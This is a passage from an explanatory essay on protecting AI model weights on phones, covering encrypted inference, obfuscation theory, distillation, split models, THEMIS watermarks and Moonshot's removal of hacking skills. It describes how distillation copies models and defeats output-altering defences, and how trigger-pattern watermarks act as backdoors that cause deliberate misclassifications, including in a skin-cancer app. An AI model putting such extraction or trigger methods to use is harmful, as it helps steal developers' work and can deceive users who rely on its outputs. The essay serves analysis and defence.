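At the fastest of these rates, a 100-token reply would take more than eight and a half hours on a data-centre chip. Without homomorphic encryption, the development board in Wu and colleagues' tests of trusted hardware took about 2 seconds to read a 128-token prompt with a model of this size. Fan and colleagues' system also used 58.9 gibibytes of memory at its peak, several times what a phone has.

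Small differences between the timings in these papers don't mean much. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported generating a token in less than 100 seconds on a graphics chip. The ROSETTA team, which included some of the same people, rebuilt Cachemir in its own software and measured 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token.

Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster, though. In 2025 a system named THOR took about ten minutes to process an input with BERT-base, a much smaller and older model. You et al. cut the same method's time to 24.6 seconds on one chip. In March 2026, *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* still described cryptographic methods for language models as "far from practical", and for phones that remains true. Faster arithmetic also wouldn't let an offline phone decrypt the answer.

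### A program that reveals only its answers

An offline phone needs a program that gives readable answers but reveals nothing else about how it works. The 2014 blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* gives the example of stock traders who could hand customers their secret trading programs. The customers could run the programs but learn nothing about the strategy beyond what the answers revealed.

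Cryptographers call this ideal a virtual black box. Someone who has the obfuscated program can feasibly learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn by querying the original on a remote server. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2001) proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

A simplified version of the proof uses a program that contains two long random passwords and a hidden message. If a user enters the first password, the program returns the second. If a user enters another program, it runs that program on the first password and prints the hidden message if the result is the second password.

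Someone who can only send questions has no realistic chance of guessing either password, so he can't write a program that passes the test. Someone who has a copy of the program doesn't need to. He enters the copy into itself. However thoroughly the developer has scrambled it, the copy still turns the first password into the second, so it passes the test and the message appears. He never has to understand any of the code. (The full proof is longer, partly because it also covers programs that are too small to take themselves as input.)

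### Does the proof rule out hiding a neural network?

The proof doesn't show that a particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It is a program that prints its secrets when it receives a copy of itself, which nobody trains a chatbot to do. Barak and colleagues also left open whether some useful class of programs could be obfuscated.

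A developer can't escape the result by restricting the method to neural networks. Assuming that factoring large numbers is hard, Barak and colleagues built similar counterexamples from only a few layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate adds up its inputs and checks whether the total passes a limit, which is roughly what a simple artificial neuron does. Somebody could therefore construct a neural network that no method can hide, so no method can work for all of them. Ordinary trained networks might still be easier to hide.

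In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai argued that obfuscation probably fails for some ordinary programs, not only contrived ones, once the attacker has some related information. Other researchers had obfuscated some very simple programs, which had suggested that only contrived ones were a problem. Attackers of real models often have related information, such as the public model that a developer fine-tuned.

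Even if obfuscation made the model a perfect black box, anyone who had the obfuscated program could copy it, as Barak and colleagues mention in a footnote. The copy would answer questions as well as the original on any suitable machine, although nobody could read its weights. Homomorphic encryption makes copying pointless because the copies can't give readable answers without the developer's key, but for the same reason the original can't work offline.

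### The weaker notion

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody who sees an obfuscated version of one should be able to tell in any reasonable time which program it came from.

The two-layer network from the discussion of practical obfuscation tools gives the same answers with weights 4 and 5 as with 8 and 2.5. An indistinguishability obfuscator would hide which pair the developer had used.

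One simple way to do this is for the developer to go through all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and ship the first one that always gives the right answers. Both versions of the network lead to the same program, so it can't reveal which version the developer started with. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes this construction for circuits. The search takes far too long, and the difficult part is finding a method that finishes in a reasonable time.

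The guarantee covers only the differences between equivalent programs. If every program that gives the same answers as the model also exposes some fact about the training data, the obfuscated program may expose it too. Still, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), which reviews the field, this is the best possible obfuscation among methods that run efficiently. If a developer had such a method, no other obfuscated version of about the same size could hide more.

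Researchers took more than a decade to propose a candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation that worked for all circuits, and the security of the early candidates was uncertain. Jain, Lin and Sahai later constructed one from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. Their work showed that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible if those assumptions hold, but not that it is efficient enough to use in practice.

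In one early line of constructions, the obfuscated program grew with the fifth power of the original's size, even after an improvement, so a program 1,000 times as large produced a result 10¹⁵ times as large. In Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction, the obfuscated program also grows much faster than the original. A newer construction, Diamond iO, replaces some of the most computationally intensive steps with lighter matrix operations. None of these constructions is close to practical for a model with billions of weights.

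### Copying a font from its letters

Even if one of these methods became efficient enough for a phone, the owner would still see the model's answers. The font industry has already had a dispute about copying from output alone.

In the 1990s the font company Bitstream developed TrueDoc, which Netscape's browser supported for a while. It let readers see a document in its author's chosen font even if they hadn't installed it. TrueDoc ran the font on the author's computer, recorded the shapes of the letters, and drew matching shapes on the reader's computer, without sending the font file. Locking the font file doesn't prevent this as long as the author's computer can display the font.

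Monotype and ITC, which together owned about 2,000 fonts, sued Bitstream. They argued that other people were using TrueDoc to reproduce fonts for readers who had never licensed them. Judge St. Eve held a trial without a jury in June 2005 and ruled for Bitstream the following month.

The judge based her decision mainly on a lack of evidence, according to Samson's summary of the case, *Monotype Imaging, Inc., et al. v. Bitstream, Inc*. Monotype and ITC had to prove that someone had actually infringed their copyrights with TrueDoc. They offered printouts of two web pages, one of them apparently a tutorial on using TrueDoc with a Monotype font. Bitstream didn't run either website, and nobody who ran them testified. The judge refused to accept the printouts as properly authenticated and found no proof that any Bitstream licensee had copied the fonts.

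She also found that Bitstream neither knew nor should have known of any infringement. TrueDoc had substantial lawful uses, with Bitstream's own fonts and those of companies that had agreed to it, and Bitstream had taken steps to prevent misuse. Its advertisements said TrueDoc worked with any font, but she didn't think Bitstream had promoted the software for infringement. The trademark and DMCA claims failed for similar reasons.

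The case therefore showed how hard it can be for an owner to prove that someone has copied a font by recording its letters, but it didn't establish that such copying is allowed.

### Copying a model from its answers

The counterpart for AI models is distillation, training a new model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models to make small ones for phones. A rival can do the same to someone else's model without its weights.

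How much the student can learn depends on what it sees. Suppose the teacher has to continue "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 60 per cent, "sofa" 30 and "roof" 10. Someone with access to all three numbers can train the student to reproduce them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, writes the quantity to minimise as a sum over the positions t in a text. Slightly simplified, it is

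loss = Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ),

where qₜ stands for the teacher's probabilities for the next token, pₜ for the student's, and D for a measure of how far apart they are. If the teacher shows only its text, the student sees "mat" and never learns that "sofa" was a reasonable alternative. The formula then reduces to ordinary training on the teacher's writing.

Recent results vary a lot with the task, and the closest copies tend to be of one narrow skill. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) describes a student with 8 billion weights that predicts which parts of a document hold readers' attention. Its teacher combined the scores of five commercial models. The student did about as well as the best of the five and only slightly worse than its teacher, at a cost of a few hundredths of a cent per document. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly reports that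 a student with 1.5 billion weights performed nearly as well as its teacher.

The gap between student and teacher is larger on broader tasks. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a student with fewer than a billion weights, intended to summarise and classify text on a user's device. Distillation closed 92 per cent of the gap to the teacher in the length of the summaries, but only 12 per cent in their faithfulness to the source. Distillation apparently copies a teacher's style much more easily than its accuracy.

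Developers of commercial frontier models hide the full reasoning and often show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained on such summaries still recovered a nontrivial part of the teacher's ability, so a developer can't rely on summaries alone to prevent copying.

Allouah and colleagues also examined defences that alter a teacher model's answers to make them less useful for training a student model. Earlier tests had assumed that the student learns equally from every answer. When the student gave more weight to the useful answers, its accuracy rose by roughly half, so the defences were weaker than those tests had suggested. They conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

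An average score can hide some of a copy's weaknesses. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained ten students on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions and found that they underestimated how varied the teacher's answers were. Distillation usually shows the student one answer per question, so it learns to treat one of many plausible answers as the only one. GPT-2 is an old model, but the explanation should apply to newer ones too. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved students in most set-ups but did little for some logic puzzles, where a few students got worse. Using a stronger teacher didn't consistently give better results on those tasks.

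### Questions without a meter

Distillation also threatens models that never leave the developer's server. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) warns that keeping weights on a server doesn't stop "extraction by a determined client". But the server's operator can charge for each question, limit how many a customer asks, check the logs for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

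An on-device model usually lacks these controls, or has only ones that a user who controls the machine can bypass. Pastuszak could send his own inputs to a locked Core ML model without recovering its key. A phone that took 20 seconds per answer would produce more than 4,000 answers a day, and the developer would have no record of them. Monotype lost partly because it couldn't prove that anyone had copied its fonts with TrueDoc, and a developer without logs might have the same difficulty in court.

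This may matter less for a general chatbot. The models on phones are much weaker than the best ones in the cloud, so a rival who wants to distil a good model would usually use a cloud model's outputs, even if they had to pay by usage. The danger is greater for a specialised model trained on data that nobody else has, such as one that detects fraud or recognises faces. These models also tend to do one narrow job, and distilled copies match the original most closely on narrow jobs.

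### A model has no alphabet

TrueDoc could make a nearly complete record of a font because a font contains only a few hundred or a few thousand shapes. Once the software has recorded each shape, the reader can see any text in that font, including text written later.

A language model has no such list. If it knows 50,000 different tokens, the number of possible ten-token prompts is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷,

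and real prompts are often hundreds of times longer. Most of these would be gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to record. A student therefore sees a tiny sample and has to generalise from it. It may behave just like its teacher on ordinary requests and quite differently on an unusual one, and whoever trained it has no complete set of shapes to check it against.

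## What can a developer do who expects the weights to be copied?

None of the defences so far is guaranteed to stop a user who controls the machine from getting a useful copy of the model. A developer who accepts this can still choose what to put on the device, mark the model so that a copy is recognisable, or limit the harm a copy could do. Some developers publish the weights, which removes the need to protect them from theft.

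### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer can keep the whole model in the cloud, so the weights never reach the phone and need no protection there. But the developer then gives up the privacy and offline use that an on-device model offers, and customers can still distil the model from its answers.

A developer can also split a model, putting the first layers on the phone and the rest on the server. In the earlier example of a two-layer network with weights 4 and 5, the phone would multiply an input of 3 by 4 and send 12 to the server, which would multiply it by 5 and return 60. An owner who copied everything on his phone would have only the 4. In an example this small, he could find the 5 by dividing 60 by 12, but if the server's part had billions of weights, he would have to train a substitute for it by distillation.

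Splitting suits language models rather badly. They write one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the layers, so the phone and the server must exchange data for each one. If an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 100-token reply spends

100 × 0.05 = 5 seconds

on travel alone. A cloud model needs only one request for the whole reply. The split keeps the user's original words on the phone, although the intermediate results may still reveal something about them.

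HybridTEE, a research system covered in Huang and colleagues' survey of on-device AI, splits a model between TrustZone on the phone and Intel's SGX on a server, mainly to get around the phone's shortage of secure memory. A developer can more simply split the work by task, using a small model on the phone for routine jobs and a better one on the server for the rest. The phone's owner can then copy only the less valuable model.

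### Fonts that arrive in pieces

W3C is working on a font technology, Incremental Font Transfer, that looks similar. A browser normally has to download a whole font before it can draw any of its letters. With Incremental Font Transfer, according to W3C, the browser first downloads a file containing some of the characters and a map of patches, which are small files that add more. It then downloads and applies the patches for the characters the page needs, and repeats this whenever new text needs more. Splitting a font into ordinary subsets can lose the rules for how characters in different subsets fit together, but this method keeps them.

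The specification isn't yet a finished standard. In July 2025 the working group applied to make it a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of W3C's process (W3C, 2025), and W3C still listed it at that stage in August 2026. *Demo of incremental font transfer* (Rieger, 2025) shows it working in a browser with added code. In April 2026 Chrome's developers announced that they intended to build a prototype (Chromestatus, *Intent to Prototype*, 2026).

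Foundries might like a system that sends readers only a few characters at a time. W3C's *Web Fonts Working Group* lists Monotype and Adobe as members of the group, and Levantovsky and Hudson, who took part in the earlier arguments over web fonts, as invited experts. But the specification's introduction explains the technology only in terms of speed and file size, especially for Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts, and doesn't mention licensing.

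The way the system handles saved pages also suggests that it wasn't designed to withhold glyphs. A reader who saves a page for offline use can't fetch more patches later, so W3C wants the browser to download all the missing pieces and save the complete font. A developer who sent weights to a phone in pieces would have much the same problem as a foundry, because the phone could collect them over time. In a split model, the server keeps its weights and sends only results. The nearest equivalent for fonts is to send a picture of the text, as some early web authors did.

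### Marking the copy

A watermark can help an owner prove that a suspicious app contains his model, though it doesn't prevent copying. He usually can't inspect the app's weights, especially if the thief has encrypted them, so the watermark has to show up in the model's answers.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes a model give a secret wrong answer when a picture contains a small pattern chosen by the owner. One of the real apps tested recognises banknotes, and it mistakes a 20-euro note for a different note when the pattern is added. Pictures without the pattern should get the same answers as before. To test a suspicious app, the owner shows it marked pictures and counts how often the secret answer appears.

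Developers usually add watermarks during training, but many app developers don't know how, and the usual formats for on-device models don't allow further training. THEMIS is therefore meant for app stores, which could mark the models in apps that developers submit. It changes the layer that scores each possible label. Suppose a marked picture scores 8 for "20 euros" and 3 for "50 euros". The tool swaps the two scores and calculates new weights that reproduce the swapped scores as closely as possible. This requires no training, and processing the banknote app took 49 seconds in all.

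The same weights also have to classify ordinary pictures, so the change can make the model less accurate. When the researchers had plenty of data like the model's own, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in every test. When they didn't know what the labels were, they built substitute data from a public collection of AI-generated images, and accuracy fell by up to 12.76 points. In the worst case, a traffic-sign model's accuracy fell from 88.06 to 75.30 per cent, so it made about twice as many mistakes.

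Huang, Zhang and colleagues recommend treating a model as a copy if it gives the secret answer to at least 40 per cent of the marked pictures. Models marked with their method did so for at least 80 per cent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unmarked model had a 10 per cent chance of giving the secret answer to each of 20 pictures. It would need 8 such answers to reach the threshold, and if the pictures were independent, the chance of this would be

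Σₖ₌₈²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004,

or about 1 in 2,400. All the pictures contain the same pattern, so they aren't really independent and the true chance could be higher. Even so, this would be much better evidence than the printouts that Monotype and ITC took to court against Bitstream.

### Would the mark survive?

The researchers also tried THEMIS on 403 apps from Google Play and succeeded with 327, or 81 per cent. An app counted as a success if it kept working and gave the secret answer to marked pictures. The test measures whether an app store could apply the mark, but not whether the mark would survive a theft. The researchers attribute the 76 failures to encrypted models and to apps that resist being rebuilt. Only 21 of the 1,366 models in these apps were encrypted, and the tool recovered 19 of those, so most of the failures must have come from apps that resist being rebuilt.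 A store with the developer's cooperation might avoid that problem.

To test whether the mark would survive, the researchers trained new models to imitate the marked ones. They report that the imitations were nearly as accurate and that the mark was still detectable. They didn't test whether it survives when a thief retrains or trims the copied model itself, reasoning that on-device models are normally read-only. That reason is weak, since THEMIS itself makes such models writable. The researchers want only authorised app stores to use the tool, but they have also published its code. They argue that a thief who used it without knowing the original mark could only write another one over it, which would leave the original detectable.

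In a later survey, Huang and colleagues are less optimistic. They warn that a thief may convert the model to another format, encrypt it, or put it in an app that handles its inputs and outputs differently. Any of these can disrupt the response that the owner is looking for while leaving the model's ordinary answers intact. For example, an app that only adds up the value of several banknotes might never show the label for any one of them.

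This kind of watermark also adds a deliberate fault to the model. One app in the study looks for skin cancer, and its marked model mislabels a melanoma image that contains the pattern. Anyone who learned the pattern could trigger this mistake, which is a good reason not to put such a mark in a medical app or a safety filter. If every user receives the same marked model, the mark can identify the model's owner but not the user who leaked it.

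The optional licence information in a WOFF file is a much simpler mark. The browser can show it to a reader who asks, but Kew and colleagues specify that it must not affect how the font looks. It is separate from the font data, so an ordinary conversion back to a desktop font removes it. Such a mark does not reduce accuracy, and it suits the "garden fence" approach because it informs people who want to know the terms, but it gives a foundry very little evidence against someone who removes it.

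### Publishing the weights

Google offers two small versions of its open model Gemma 4 for phones, E2B and E4B. Google (2026) describes Gemma 4 as the base model for Gemini Nano 4, the next generation of the model it supplies with Android, and reports that Gemini Nano has reached more than 140 million devices. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the faster version of Nano 4 comes from E2B and the more capable one from E4B.

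Google's announcements to Android developers stress convenience. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* says that developers can try out features with Gemma 4 before the new phones arrive, and that code they write for it will work on Nano 4 devices without changes. This gives developers a reason to use the open model and gives Google more apps for Nano 4, and neither benefit depends on keeping the base model secret.

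Someone who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would therefore get an optimised model related to one that can be downloaded legally. The optimisations have some value, since Google promises up to four times the speed of the previous version and up to 60 per cent less battery use. But most of what a thief could want from a small general-purpose model is available for free.

What he gains from the theft is roughly

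V − F − C,

where V is the value of the stolen model to him, F the value of the best free alternative and C the cost of extraction. Suppose a company would get 100,000 dollars' worth of use from the stolen model and 95,000 from a free one. The theft is worth at most 5,000 dollars, so even a weak lock that costs 10,000 to break makes it pointless. Without the free model, the same theft would bring in 90,000. A company would also have to consider the risk of a lawsuit, which makes the free model more attractive still.

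This argument works well for general assistants but is much weaker for specialised models. Nobody gives away a fraud detector trained on one bank's records. A criminal who wants to fool that bank needs to know how the bank's detector behaves, and a free model of similar quality may be a poor guide. Some people also break copy protection for sport and don't care what the model is worth.

Publishing a base model also weakens the protection on any locked, fine-tuned version the company sells, because attackers can use the public weights to undo many of the disguises applied to the locked ones.

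### Leaving out dangerous material

A developer can try to make the model less dangerous before anyone has a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it intended to publish. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this skill to security material in the training data and to security tasks the model practised on. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

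Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
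| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

This is useful evidence, because developers rarely publish the same model's results with and without a safety measure. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they reversed only a small part of its improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17, or about a sixth.

The released model is still very capable. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government agencies had already found Kimi K3 capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The agencies used a different test from Moonshot's, but a successor that scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test is probably at least as dangerous.

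Moonshot had a more limited aim. It wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The scores fit that aim fairly well. The cuts kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from overtaking DeepSeek's open model on this test, and Moonshot also ranks it behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders find flaws in their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review.

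The model still seems useful for ordinary programming after the cuts. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Without a score for the uncut version, it is unclear whether the cuts lowered its score.

How long the effect would last is even less certain. People can quickly remove safeguards from a model whose weights they have, as Forkast noted when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Leaving out training material should be harder to reverse, because the model would have to be trained on what it missed. But anyone with the weights can do further training, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much recovering the missing 9.5 points would take.

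### What a copy can cost

When somebody copies a font, the foundry loses licence fees. It can't recall the copy, but it can charge a company it catches using one, and the late payment makes up for much of the loss. People who read text set in the unlicensed font aren't harmed.

A copied model can cost its developer money in the same way, but it can also hurt other people. A copy comes without the controls of a hosted service, and the developer can't update its safeguards. Attackers can also search a copy for errors in private, as the researchers who studied SafetyCore did. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker could also change a copied model and put it back into an app. In their example, a traffic-sign model works normally until it is given an image of a sign with a particular mark.

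Money can't undo the spread of a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Weights that leak from a device would create the same risk, whatever their licence forbids.

### Which models to ship

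A cautious developer could decide what to ship by imagining that the weights become public on the first day.

| Kind of model | Main harm if someone copies it | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with free equivalents | Very little | Ship it with a light lock, or publish it |
| Specialised model trained on private data | A rival saves the cost of the data and training | Ship it if a delay is valuable enough, otherwise use a server |
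| Safety filter or identity check | Attackers look for its errors in private | Ship it only if it still works reasonably well against people who have the weights, and replace it regularly |
| Model with dangerous abilities | Misuse that nobody can monitor or stop | Keep it on a guarded server, or remove the abilities first |

The last row matters less for phones at present, because the most capable models don't fit on them. Forkast gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.4 terabytes, about 140 times the estimated size of Apple's 20-billion-weight model. But small models are improving, so developers should test each new generation for dangerous abilities before they ship it, even if the last one was harmless.

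Delay has some value even for dangerous abilities. Moonshot argues that such abilities should spread gradually, which would give defenders time to repair their software. A lock on a phone is a poor way to create this delay, because the delay ends as soon as one person breaks the lock. A developer who keeps the model on a server can choose when the delay ends, and can extend it if the defenders aren't ready.
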